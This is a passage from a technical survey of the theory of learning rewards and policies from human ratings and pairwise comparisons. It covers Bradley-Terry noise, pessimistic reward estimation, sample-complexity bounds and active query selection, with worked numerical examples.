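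For two actions whose average ratings lie between 0 and 1, the paper states that the number of ratings needed is less than 0.25σ_c² times the number of comparisons. Ratings would then need fewer answers whenever σ_c is below 2. However, the proof compares numbers of answers that probability bounds show to be sufficient, and the learner may need fewer. The proof also counts the ratings of only one of the two actions. With the exact large-sample error rates for Gaussian ratings, the number of ratings needed is between 0.96σ_c² and σ_c² times the number of comparisons, so ratings need fewer answers when σ_c is below about 1. This agrees with the break-even point for random noise with two items.

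A bias that affects both formats equally therefore has almost no effect on which is better, and the choice again depends on the noise. The assumption of "equal" noise also matters, because Bradley-Terry noise of scale 1 is large when rewards differ by at most 1. Even the largest possible gap gives only 73% correct comparisons. Raters who compare more consistently than that would move the break-even point in favour of comparisons.

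Ji and colleagues conclude that comparisons have an advantage in their theory because the standard model of comparisons assumes milder bias and noise. They infer from the success of comparisons in practice that human comparisons probably are less biased and less noisy. That is plausible, but pooling could also explain the success. Developers usually pool data from many raters, and different offsets harm pooled ratings more than pooled comparisons, as in the example with raters A and B. The paper models a single annotator and leaves groups to future work.

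### Ratings that beat rankings under any miscalibration

Wang and Shah let an adversary choose a different f for each rater and show that the scores are still useful. Their smallest case has two items and two raters, with each rater randomly assigned one item to score. Neither rater scores both items, so there are no comparisons, and a learner that uses only rankings has to guess which item is better.

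In the worst case, choosing the item with the higher score is no better than guessing. If true scores lie between 0 and 1 and one rater adds 1 to everything, that rater's item always gets the higher score, but it is the better item only half the time. No other fixed rule can guarantee better than a guess either. If a rule chooses the item with the lower score for some pair of scores, the adversary can use two raters who agree perfectly and give exactly those scores, and the rule is then wrong at least half the time.

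The solution is to choose at random, but to favour the higher score more strongly when the two ratings are further apart. The learner picks the item with the higher score with probability

(1 + w(gap between the ratings))/2,

where w is any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to, but not including, 1, such as w(x) = x/(1 + x). The table applies this to replies 1 and 2, with true scores of 7 and 6, and to raters A (−3) and B (+2) from the earlier example.

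| Assignment | Rating of reply 1 | Rating of reply 2 | Probability of choosing reply 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scores reply 1, B scores reply 2 | 4 | 8 | 10% |
| B scores reply 1, A scores reply 2 | 9 | 3 | 93% |

The two assignments are equally likely, so the learner is right 51.4% of the time. It does better than guessing because the ratings are 6 points apart when the lenient rater scores the better reply and only 4 points apart when the lenient rater scores the worse one, so a large gap is slightly better evidence than a small one.

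The general proof rests on the same fact. Let x₁ be the higher true score and x₂ the lower. Reply 1's rating minus reply 2's is f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂) under one assignment and f₂(x₁) − f₁(x₂) under the other. These two differences add up to

[f₁(x₁) − f₁(x₂)] + [f₂(x₁) − f₂(x₂)],

which is positive because both functions are increasing. So either both differences favour reply 1, or the one that favours it is larger than the one that favours reply 2. Since the probability of following the higher score rises with the gap, the learner is right more than half the time on average.

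The adversary can make the advantage arbitrarily small. If B adds 20 points instead of 2, the learner is right only 50.1% of the time. If raters are in fact well calibrated, always choosing the higher score would never be wrong, but for ratings of 7 and 6 the rule chooses the better reply 75% of the time. The guarantee also depends on assigning raters to replies at random. If A always scored reply 1 and B always scored reply 2, the learner would be right only 10% of the time.

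With more raters, the learner can pair them up, apply the rule to each pair and take a majority vote, which also beats guessing. Wang and Shah prove that the mean and the median of the ratings cannot guarantee better-than-chance accuracy with any number of raters. With four raters, two for each item, the adversary can choose offsets of 0, 1, 2 and 6. If true scores lie between 0 and 1, the item with the most lenient rater then always has the higher mean. In this worst case, the largest offset grows with the number of raters. If raters are instead drawn at random from a fixed population whose scores have a finite spread, the mean settles on the right order as their number grows.

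The same idea improves a full ranking. Suppose each rater scores one pair of items, the pairs are assigned at random, and every true order is equally likely. The learner first finds an order that agrees with all the comparisons implied by the scores. Where these comparisons do not determine the order of two neighbouring items, it applies the random rule to scores from two different raters. Wang and Shah prove that this recovers the whole order more often than any method that uses only the comparisons. In their simulations, the improvement shrank as the number of items grew, because the method only swaps neighbours.

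### Who rates what

The three groups of theorems favour different formats because they give raters different tasks.

| | Hidden thresholds | One shared distortion | Any distortion per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rates what | The learner chooses the items for each rater | Fixed data | Random assignment of a few items to each rater |
| What raters can compare | Any two items, without error | Two actions, with noise | Only the items they have already scored |
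| Which format does better | Comparisons | Comparisons if they are free of the bias; otherwise it depends on the noise | Ratings |

Wang and Shah derive their comparisons from the ratings, so by the data-processing inequality the ratings are at least as informative as the comparisons. In the work of Villemaud and colleagues, the comparisons are separate answers that cannot be derived from the ratings, because two items in the same bin always get the same ratings. Wang and Shah limit their claim to careful work such as peer review. They note that crowd workers who spend little time on each question may give ratings that contradict their own comparisons, and that these workers often compare faster than they rate.

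The two papers also agree where their models overlap. On a two-point scale, the random rule for two raters beats guessing only if at least one rater's threshold lies between the two items' scores. Villemaud and colleagues need the same condition to separate the items. If no threshold lies there, each rater gives the same rating to either item, so randomising cannot help.

If the same person sees both replies, a developer can collect ratings and use only the order of each rater's own scores. No increasing distortion of the scale can reverse that order. But a coarse scale can still produce ties, and the order will be less reliable than a direct comparison if people rate less consistently than they compare. If each person sees only one reply, as when a company shows two versions of a chatbot to different users, the developer has no comparisons to collect and must rely on ratings. The developer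 then needs enough randomly assigned users for their differences in leniency to average out.

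## Proofs on learning a reward function and a policy

A chatbot must answer new prompts, so instead of scoring a fixed list of replies, the learner estimates a reward function r(x, y) of the prompt x and the reply y. It then picks replies with a high estimated reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the bounds depend on d instead of the number of items.

What matters to the developer is again the loss of the resulting policy:

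loss(π̂) = E[r(x, π*(x)) − r(x, π̂(x))],

where π̂(x) is the reply the learner picks, π*(x) is the best reply, and the average runs over prompts. A very wrong estimate can have no loss at all. If the learner scores the three replies from the running example at 20, 3 and −4 instead of 7, 6 and 5, it still picks reply 1. An estimate that is accurate almost everywhere can also have a large loss, because the policy picks whichever reply has the highest estimate, and that may be a reply whose estimate is far too high.

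### Accurate rewards, bad policies

Zhu and colleagues prove that the error of the maximum-likelihood reward shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) with n comparisons. Their measure of error covers only feature differences between replies that raters compared, so the theorem does not bound the error on replies unlike those in the data. They also construct a four-action problem in which the policy that maximises the estimated reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

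For a smaller example, suppose three replies have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and raters follow Bradley-Terry with σ = 1. They compare reply 1 with reply 2 n times, but reply 1 with reply 3 only once. Reply 3 wins that comparison with probability 0.27. When it does, maximum likelihood gives it the highest reward the score range allows, so the learner picks reply 3 and loses 1. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.27 however large n is. A single lucky rating can also put a bad reply first.

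Zhu and colleagues analyse pessimism as a remedy. The learner keeps every reward function that fits the answers reasonably well, and values each policy by the least favourable of them. In the example, a reply that is 2.9 points worse than reply 1 would still win a single comparison 5% of the time. A learner using a 95% confidence level therefore values reply 3 at 2.9 points below reply 1, and picks reply 1.

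For a weighted sum of features, the pessimistic value of a policy is its estimated reward minus

f × ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ̄ − v)‖.

Here φ̄ is the average feature list of the policy's replies, v is a reference feature list, Σ is the average of ΔφΔφᵀ over the compared pairs, λ is a small constant, and f sets the width of the confidence set. The penalty is large when few comparisons bear on the difference between φ̄ and v. The formula includes a reference because comparisons give information only about differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the feature list that occurs most often in the data.

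With pessimism, the loss is at most of order √(d/n) times the same coverage factor, calculated for the best policy. So the data only needs to cover the best replies well. No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. Zhu and colleagues also simulated their four-action problem with 10 to 500 comparisons. As comparisons were added, the error of the maximum-likelihood reward shrank but the policy based on it did not improve, while the loss of the pessimistic policy fell towards zero. They see this as a reason for the usual penalty on moving away from the starting model, which keeps the trained model close to replies that the data covers.

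### Counting interactions and answers separately

A robot that learns by acting also has to find out what its actions do, which takes interactions with the environment as well as human answers. Wang, Liu and Jin, in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that such a learner can use an existing reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged. An interface supplies the algorithm with rewards and works them out from comparisons:

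1. The interface runs a random policy once and keeps that attempt as a reference.
2. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new attempt, the interface consults all the reward functions that still fit the earlier answers. If they nearly agree on how the attempt differs from the reference, it returns that difference without asking anyone.
3. If they disagree, raters compare the attempt with the reference m times. The interface converts the share of wins to a gap, so 73% becomes a gap of 1 under Bradley-Terry with σ = 1.
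4. The interface then discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

The algorithm needs as many interactions as it would with true rewards. The number of human answers is of order

d_R² / (α²g²),

ignoring logarithms. Here α is the smallest slope of the noise curve over all possible gaps, and g is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate. The eluder dimension d_R limits how often reward functions that agree on all earlier cases can still disagree on a new one. It is about d for a weighted sum of d features.

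The theorem assumes that the true reward belongs to a known class and that the learner knows the noise curve. It also treats the m answers about one pair as independent, which is more plausible for m different raters than for one rater who answers m times.

The number of answers does not grow with the number of interactions, but it can still be large. In a problem with S states, A actions and H steps per attempt, the bounds for a loss of ε are of order H³SA/ε² attempts and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) answers. With 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.2, the bounds give 2,500 answers per attempt, ignoring constants. One factor of SA in the bound on answers seems to be an artifact of the general argument. A learner could estimate each of the SA rewards separately with about H²/(α²ε²) answers each, which would reduce the ratio to 2.5 answers per attempt.

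The benchmark in this theorem is standard reinforcement learning, which receives its rewards from the environment and needs no raters. The theorem therefore shows that learning from comparisons requires no extra interactions with the environment, but not that comparisons are as good as human ratings. The same interface would work with ratings. Which format then needs fewer answers depends on the noise and the gaps, as it does for fixed items.

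No reward function can describe cyclic preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. For such preferences, Wang and colleagues look for a policy, possibly a random mixture, that no other policy beats more than half the time. They find it by solving a two-player game.

### Large reward ranges

The slope α can be tiny. Let R be the largest possible gap between two rewards, which is twice the score range B. Under Bradley-Terry with σ = 1, α is p(1 − p) at that gap, or roughly e^(−R) when R is large. The same quantity appears in the bounds of Zhu and colleagues. The bound on the number of answers contains the factor 1/α², roughly e^(2R), so increasing R from 5 to 8 multiplies the bound by about 400. The bound for Gaussian ratings has no such factor.

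Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that the exp(R_max) factor reflects a real weakness in the way many algorithms choose pairs. These algorithms compare new replies with replies from the weak starting model. Once the new replies win almost every time, the comparisons reveal little about which new reply is best. Chen and colleagues' algorithm starts with a weak opponent too, but at each stage it looks for a policy that beats the current opponent almost as often as the best policy would, and uses that policy as the next opponent.

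Suppose the best policy is 8 points above the first opponent, and the learner can get within 2 percentage points of the best policy's win rate. The best policy wins 99.97% of the time, so the learner finds one that wins about 98%, which is 3.9 points above the opponent and 4.1 below the best policy. When that policy becomes the new opponent, the same accuracy gets the learner within 0.8 points of the best policy, and a third stage gets it within 0.1. If the opponent stayed the same, getting within 0.1 points would require distinguishing a win rate of 99.966% from 99.963%.

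The resulting bound is of order dR⁷/ε², again ignoring logarithms. R⁷ is smaller than e^(2R) once R exceeds about 7. At R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million and e^(2R) is about 485 million. The theorem therefore shows how the number of answers needed grows with R, but it is not a practical estimate of how many to collect. It also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features, though an appendix relaxes this condition.

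An experiment in which a reward model judged the replies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fits the explanation. After two rounds of training, models trained on pairs of their own replies and models trained on pairs that matched their replies with the starting model's both beat the starting model 87% of the time. Their average rewards were −3.35 and −4.09 respectively, a difference that hardly showed in the win rate against the weak starting model.

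Better opponents don't help if the starting model almost never writes a good reply. Chen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the best policy is not too far from the starting model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) cites worst-case proofs that a learner in this case needs about as many samples as it takes to see one good reply. If one reply in 10,000 is good, the learner needs on the order of 10,000 replies before it has a good one to show a rater, whether the rater compares replies or rates them.

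Kim and colleagues also show why it helps to collect new pairs from the model as it improves. Let C measure how much less the replies in the data vary in relevant ways than those of the target policy. They prove that a learner restricted to pairs from the starting model needs of order C/ε² comparisons in the worst case, and they give C ln(1/ε) for one that draws fresh pairs each round. The second figure cannot be the full count when answers are noisy, because a comparison carries at most 0.25 of Fisher information when σ = 1, so measuring a gap to within ε takes at least 4/ε² comparisons under any design. Fresh pairs can at best remove the factor of C from the 1/ε² term.

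### Faster rates with a penalty for change

The loss defined above leaves out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. With the penalty, developers maximise

E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π‖π₀)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the trained policy π from π₀. A loss measured on this objective falls faster. Suppose two replies start out equally likely, their gap is 1, and τ = 1. The best policy gives the better reply 73% of the time. A learner that overestimates the gap by 0.2 gives it 77% of the time and loses 0.0037. An error of 0.1 costs 0.00095, about a quarter as much.

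The loss is roughly proportional to the squared error because the objective is smooth and flat at its maximum. The squared error falls as 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, so reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of 1/ε comparisons instead of 1/ε². Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove this rate for Bradley-Terry and for more general preferences, which can be cyclic (A over B, B over C, C over A). They also prove that a learner that collects comparisons over T rounds has a total loss of order log T. The earlier result for general preferences was of order √T.

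Their algorithm is greedy, meaning that it uses the maximum-likelihood estimate unadjusted, without pessimism. The penalty prevents the failure in the three-reply example. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalised policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by a number between e^(−1/τ) and e^(1/τ). Every reply therefore keeps some of its starting probability, and the learner keeps collecting comparisons that can correct the effect of a lucky win. The guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty shrinks, because the bound contains a factor of e^(1/τ), which is 2.7 for τ = 1 and 22,000 for τ = 0.1.

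According to Wu and colleagues, Zhao and co-authors had already proved the same orders, log T and 1/ε, for numeric feedback, where the learner observes rewards directly. The faster rate therefore comes from the penalty, not the form of the feedback. This agreement is between upper bounds, so it gives little information about constants. It also depends on rewards between 0 and 1, where the Bradley-Terry curve is never flat. Numbers have a clearer advantage when they are noiseless. Kim and colleagues prove faster rates for a learner that sees exact differences in reward, as when one model learns from another model's scores, but human ratings are not exact.

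Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, judges a learned reward only by whether it ranks the best reply first. If the best reply leads every alternative by at least a fixed margin, the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, and an expected loss of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons. The smaller the margin, the slower the fall. With two replies, making a wrong majority ten times less likely takes about 19 extra comparisons if their rewards differ by 1, and about 1,800 if they differ by 0.1. The margin has to hold under every reward function the learner considers, including the false ones. Chatbots often write near-copies with almost equal rewards, which break this condition, although picking the wrong near-copy loses almost no reward.

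A weaker condition allows close calls as long as they are rare. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, describe the clarity of preferences by a number c between 0 and 1. The share of prompts on which the best reply's win probability is within t of ½ may be at most a multiple of t^(c/(1−c)). The loss is then at most a multiple of

(squared error of the reward)^(1/(3−2c)).

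If the squared error falls by a factor of 100, this bound falls by a factor of 4.6 when c = 0, 10 when c = ½, and almost 100 when c is close to 1. The result holds for any estimate of the reward, including estimates learned from ratings.

Clear preferences matter most when the learner assumes little about the reward. For a neural network with ten inputs and a reward that is smooth to second order, Luo and colleagues' bounds imply that halving the loss takes about 2 million times as much data when c = 0 and about 130 times as much when c is close to 1. These are worst-case figures, and real rewards presumably have more structure than smoothness.

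### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a general form of the trade-off between margin and connectivity that arises with best-of-N pairs. The share of test pairs that the learned reward orders correctly is at least

(share of pairs with a gap of at least k) − D × complexity/(k²λ)

for any k, where D is a constant. The complexity term measures how flexible the class of reward functions is, and it shrinks as the learner collects more comparisons.

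Connectivity, λ, depends on which pairs raters compared. It is the smallest ratio, over any two reward functions the learner might choose, of how much they differ on the compared pairs to how much they differ on test replies. If two functions agree on every compared pair but disagree on the test, λ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. For a fixed list of items, λ corresponds to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian.

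In simulations with 16 items, accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Choosing the losing replies to maximise λ helped when the gaps were large but could not compensate for small gaps.

Pukdee and colleagues also calculated both quantities for four real datasets. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each and tested all four models on UltraFeedback, a general dataset of instructions and replies. They used another reward model to determine the correct answers.

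| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP would rank last on margins alone, but it came second, which its high connectivity may explain. Four datasets provide only limited evidence, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because it was tested on its own kind of data.

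### When Bradley-Terry is false

If Bradley-Terry holds, a learner with unlimited data recovers the true win rate of every pair that raters compare. Pukdee and colleagues prove that otherwise the learner finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true win rates, as measured by the average Kullback-Leibler divergence over pairs, weighted by how often raters compare each pair.

How often raters compare each pair of replies can determine which reply the learner ranks highest. Suppose reply 1 beats reply 2, reply 2 beats reply 3, and reply 3 beats reply 1, each 70% of the time. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the learner gives all the replies the same reward. If raters never compare replies 1 and 3, the learner estimates a reward gap of 0.85 between replies 1 and 2 and another of 0.85 between replies 2 and 3, so it ranks reply 1 highest. It then predicts that reply 1 beats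 reply 3 84% of the time, but the true figure is 30%. If raters instead never compare replies 1 and 2, the learner ranks reply 2 highest.

More data does not remove this error. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley-Terry model held and 6.6 when it did not, although the learned rewards were about equally close to their target in both cases.

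A good fit does not show that the rewards measure what people value, either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly whenever a developer draws the winning and losing replies independently, for example from a strong model and a weak one, even though no person has judged the replies. The reward is then the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, as with best-of-N pairs.

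### What comparisons cannot identify

Sometimes a policy can improve on one prompt only by getting worse on another, and the size of the gaps in quality between answers then matters. Suppose a developer can train either model A, which gives the better answer to a medical question, or model B, which writes the better poem. Raters never err, so they prefer A's medical answer and B's poem. The table gives two sets of gaps that fit these preferences.

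| | Gap on the medical question | Gap on the poem | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 100 | 0.2 | A |
| Second case | 0.2 | 100 | B |

The comparisons are identical in both cases, however many the developer collects. Any method that relies only on them must choose the same model in both, or choose at random with the same odds, so it cannot always be right in both. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use this argument in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* to prove that no algorithm that learns only from comparisons can always find the most preferred model.

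The theorem matters only when the developer faces such a trade-off. If one model can give the better reply to every prompt, the order of the replies is enough. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a model on comparisons, the loss on 27 of 100 held-out prompts ended higher than it began. They conclude that training involves trade-offs between prompts, but overfitting or mislabelled pairs could also explain some of the increases.

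Their proof also assumes that the answers contain no noise. If raters follow Bradley-Terry with a known σ, they pick the worse option more often when the gap is small, so the gaps can be calculated from the win rates. With σ = 1, win rates of 88% on the medical question and 62% on the poem mean gaps of 2 and 0.5, so A is better. The theorem therefore does not contradict the proofs that the maximum-likelihood reward converges.

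That reply requires the correct noise model, and the choice of model can change the decision. Suppose model A gives the better answer to a medical question, with a win rate of 99%, and model B writes the better poem on ten prompts, with a win rate of 60% on each. Under Bradley-Terry with σ = 1, A gains 4.6 and B gains a total of 4.1, so A is better. Under Thurstone's model with σ = 1, A gains 2.33 and B gains a total of 2.5, so B is better. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if the learner does not know the noise curve, it can be impossible to determine which policy is best, even with only two candidates.

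Even if the curve from reward gaps to win rates is unknown, comparisons give some information about the size of the gaps as long as the curve is the same for every pair, because equal win rates then mean equal gaps. A learner could line up replies so that each beats the next 60% of the time, and measure a large gap by counting the steps. This fails if the noise varies between prompts. Suppose the medical gap is 2 with σ = 2, because raters find medicine hard to judge, and the poem gap is 1 with σ = 0.5. The win rates are 73% and 88%. A learner that assumes σ = 1 everywhere infers gaps of 1 and 2 and picks B, although A is better.

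Whitfill and Slocum make a similar objection. Almost everyone prefers correct spelling to an obvious error, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so Bradley-Terry assigns both improvements about the same value. They also object that datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair, too few to estimate a win rate. This objection is weaker, since a reward model with a limited number of weights pools the answers from many similar pairs.

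Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters how much they would pay to replace one reply with the other, and fitting the reward differences to these amounts by least squares. They prove that this finds the most preferred model with unlimited data, provided that the amounts are correct and that value is proportional to money. Five raters gave over 25,000 such judgements and reported that each took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison. The raters did not actually pay. Whitfill and Slocum also divide each rater's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, which assumes that all raters care equally strongly on average.

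A reward function trained on these amounts of money predicted new amounts with a 56% smaller squared error than one trained on comparisons, so the amounts contain a consistent signal. But the test favoured the first function, because only that one had learned to predict amounts of money.

A developer could also settle such a trade-off without numbers, by asking a rater to choose between the two improvements, the better medical answer or the better poem. The theorem does not apply to this choice because it covers only comparisons between replies to the same prompt. If the rater never errs, one such choice would decide between models A and B, although it would not show how much more one improvement matters than the other.

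## Choosing which question to ask next

A well-chosen question, like the one about the medical answer and the poem, can give the learner more information than many ordinary comparisons. In active query selection, the learner uses the answers so far to choose each new question.

Binary search is the simplest case. Suppose a rater finds replies beyond a certain length too long, and the learner wants to locate that limit to within 1/1,024 of the possible range. The learner asks whether a reply of the middle length is too long, discards the half of the range that the answer rules out, and repeats. Ten error-free answers are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

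A fixed error rate makes the search longer but preserves most of the benefit of choosing questions. If each answer is right with probability 0.75, it carries at most 0.19 bits, so finding one of 1,024 positions, which requires 10 bits, takes at least about 53 answers. A Bayesian version of binary search comes close to this minimum. The learner gives each position a probability and always asks about the point with half the total probability on either side. Each answer multiplies the probabilities on the side it indicates by 1.5 and those on the other side by 0.5, so later answers can correct a wrong one. Doubling the precision takes only about five more answers. A simpler method, asking each of the ten questions 23 times and taking the majority, succeeds about 95% of the time but takes 230 answers.

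### When answers approach coin flips

Real raters are least reliable close to the limit, which is where binary search places most of its questions. Suppose lengths are scaled so that the range is 1, and the rater perceives the distance between a reply's length and the limit with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1. Under Thurstone's model, a question is most informative at the limit, where its Fisher information is 2/(πσ²), or about 64. The learner therefore needs at least 15,700 answers to estimate the limit with a standard error of 0.001, however it chooses the questions. Halving that error takes four times as many answers.

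Choosing the questions still helps, but only by a constant factor. When the limit is near the middle of the range, a learner that spreads its questions evenly over all lengths needs about 3.5 times as many answers as one that asks close to the limit.

Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, attribute to Jamieson and co-authors a condition that covers both kinds of error:

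P(correct answer) ≥ ½ + min{δ₀, μ|gap|^β}.

When β = 0, the error rate stays below a fixed number less than ½, and the logarithmic saving remains. When β = 1, the advantage over a coin flip shrinks in proportion to the gap, as it does in the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models when gaps are small. Detecting an advantage of size a takes on the order of 1/a² answers, so locating the limit to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε^(2β) answers for any β above zero. For β = 1 this is 1/ε², the same order as averaging noisy ratings.

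### Ranking with known features

A thousand items have 1000! possible orders, and log₂(1000!) is about 8,529, so a learner that considers all orders possible needs at least 8,530 error-free comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm, needs at most 8,977, whereas comparing every pair would take 499,500.

Known features can greatly reduce this number. Suppose the items are cups of coffee with different amounts of sugar, and the rater prefers whichever cup is closer to an ideal amount that the learner doesn't know. Comparing two cups shows which side of their midpoint the ideal is on. The 499,500 midpoints divide the line into at most 499,501 intervals, each corresponding to one ranking of the cups. Binary search over the midpoints finds the right interval with 19 comparisons. A learner that picks pairs at random needs about 333,000 on average, because it must happen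 to pick the two pairs whose midpoints are closest to the ideal on either side.

With d features, the points equally far from two items form a hyperplane instead of a midpoint. The hyperplanes for all pairs of n items divide the space into at most about n^(2d) regions, so identifying the right one takes about 2d log₂ n bits. For 1,000 items, an exact count gives at most 37 bits with two features and 168 with ten. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) gives an algorithm that needs on the order of d log n comparisons on average if all possible rankings are equally likely. The algorithm adds items one at a time and makes a comparison only if earlier answers do not already imply its result. Once k items are ranked, adding another multiplies the number of possible rankings by only about 1 + 2d/k, so the learner can usually place later items without any new comparisons.

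This requires raters who judge by the known features and make no errors. The questions that remain open are also those where the two items are most nearly equal. In the coffee example, the average interval covers two millionths of the range. If σ is a tenth of the range, 15,700 comparisons would still leave hundreds of intervals within one standard error of the estimate, so the learner would have a good approximate ranking but not the exact one.

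### Adding comparisons to labels

A developer who wants to know which replies are acceptable would naturally ask for labels, which are yes-or-no judgements about single replies. Comparisons give no information about where the cut-off for acceptable replies lies, but they can greatly reduce the number of labels needed.

Suppose 1,000 replies lie evenly spaced around a circle in a plane of two features, and each reply's score is a weighted sum of its features. The unacceptable replies then form an unbroken arc, which may contain only one reply. A learner that can ask only for labels may have to check nearly every reply to find that one. If it can also ask for comparisons, it can find the worst reply first. Scores fall steadily from the best reply to the worst in both directions around the circle, so comparing two neighbours shows the direction in which scores fall. One comparison rules out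 half the circle, and nine more locate the worst reply. The learner then finds each end of the arc by binary search, using nine labels per end, for a total of 28 questions.

*Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (Kane, Lovett, Moran and Zhang, 2017) introduced the inference dimension to describe when such savings are possible. It is the smallest k for which any k items include at least one whose label follows from the labels and comparisons of the others. With labels alone, the circle has no finite inference dimension, because any reply could be the only unacceptable one. Comparisons allow more inferences. For example, if two replies are acceptable and the second scores higher than the first, every point further along the straight line from the first through the second is also acceptable.

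If k is finite, the learner can work in rounds:

1. Pick 2k unsettled items at random.
2. Ask for their labels and sort them by comparisons.
3. Settle every other item whose label follows from these answers.

Each round settles more than half of the remaining items on average. If we add one more random item to the 2k, any k of the resulting 2k + 1 items include one whose label follows from the others. We can remove that item and repeat until only k − 1 items remain, so at least k + 2 of the 2k + 1 items have labels that follow from the rest. The added item is equally likely to be any of the 2k + 1, so its label follows from the other 2k with probability at least (k + 2)/(2k + 1), which is more than half. With k = 5, a round takes 10 labels and at most 25 comparisons, so about ten rounds, or 350 questions, settle 1,000 items. A million items take about twenty rounds.

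The inference dimension is not always finite. For scores that are weighted sums of features, Kane and co-authors prove that a logarithmic number of questions is enough if no item lies too close to the cut-off, or if each item can be described with a limited number of digits. Without either condition, the learner may again need a number of questions proportional to the number of items, even with comparisons.

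*Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu et al., 2017) allows errors in both comparisons and labels. Its method uses comparisons to sort the items and then labels to locate the cut-off in the sorted list, so the number of labels no longer depends on the number of features. Swapping two neighbours in the list does little harm, because it moves the cut-off by at most a place or so. But fully sorting 1,000 replies takes up to 8,977 comparisons and saves at most about 990 labels, so it reduces the total cost only if a comparison costs less than about a ninth as much as a label.

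### Expected information gain

Most problems lack such tidy geometry, and the learner needs a general way to score candidate questions. Let b(w) be its belief about the true scores w, and b(w | a) its belief after the answer a. The information gained about the actual scores is log₂ of the ratio b(w | a)/b(w). By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals P(a | w)/P(a), where P(a) is the probability the learner gave to the answer in advance. Averaging over all scores and answers gives

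expected gain = E[log₂ P(a | w) − log₂ P(a)] = H(answer) − average H(answer, given w).

The last expression is the earlier rule for the information in a noisy answer, and the learner can calculate it for each candidate question before asking any of them. The table gives its value for three pairs under Bradley-Terry with σ = 1.

| Pair | Learner's belief about the gap | Predicted win rate of the first reply | Expected gain |
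|---|---|---|---|
| A | Exactly 0 | 50% | 0 bits |
| B | 2 or −2, equally likely | 50% | 0.47 bits |
| C | 1 or 3, equally likely | 84% | 0.07 bits |

Uncertainty sampling, a popular shortcut, selects the pair whose predicted split is closest to even. It ranks pairs A and B equally and ranks A above C, although the answer about A would teach the learner nothing. Because it uses only the predicted split, it can't distinguish a pair the rater will be unsure about, like A, from one where the learner is unsure what the rater will say, like B.

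### D-optimal design

The exact calculation is slow when a reward has thousands of weights. Liu and colleagues point out that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it to comparisons is a logistic regression on the differences between the replies' features. The learner can then choose questions using D-optimal design, a criterion from the statistics of experiments.

Let M be the Fisher information matrix, the sum of p(1 − p)ΔφΔφᵀ over the comparisons so far. With enough data, the learner's belief about the weights is roughly normal with covariance M⁻¹, and the volume of its confidence region is proportional to 1/√(det M). D-optimal design picks the question that increases det M the most. One more comparison multiplies the determinant by

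1 + p(1 − p)v, with v = Δφᵀ M⁻¹ Δφ,

where v is the variance of the estimated gap between the two replies. The entropy of a normal distribution with covariance M⁻¹ is a constant minus ½ log₂ det M, so the comparison reduces it by ½ log₂(1 + p(1 − p)v) bits. D-optimal design is therefore an approximation to expected information gain, suited to a learner that already has a rough estimate.

Suppose replies have two features, length and politeness, and M is diagonal with entries of 100 for length and 4 for politeness. The learner can ask about pair A, whose replies differ by 3 units of length (v = 9/100 = 0.09), or pair B, whose replies differ by 1 unit of politeness (v = 1/4 = 0.25). If it predicts an even split for both, A would increase the determinant by 2.25% and B by 6.25%. It should ask about B because it knows little about the value of politeness, even though the replies in B differ less.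 If it still predicts an even split for A but expects one of the replies in B to win more than 90% of the time, p(1 − p) for B falls below 0.09 and A becomes the better question.

### Settling the order of every pair

D-optimal design reduces uncertainty about the weights as a whole, but a learner that only wants to know which reply in each pair is better can often do with less. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose rules for this goal. Suppose the estimated gap is 3 ± 1 for one pair and 0.1 ± 0.5 for another. The learner is less certain about the size of the first gap but already knows its sign. Zhao and Jun's simpler rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

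margin of error − |estimated gap|,

which is −2 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second.

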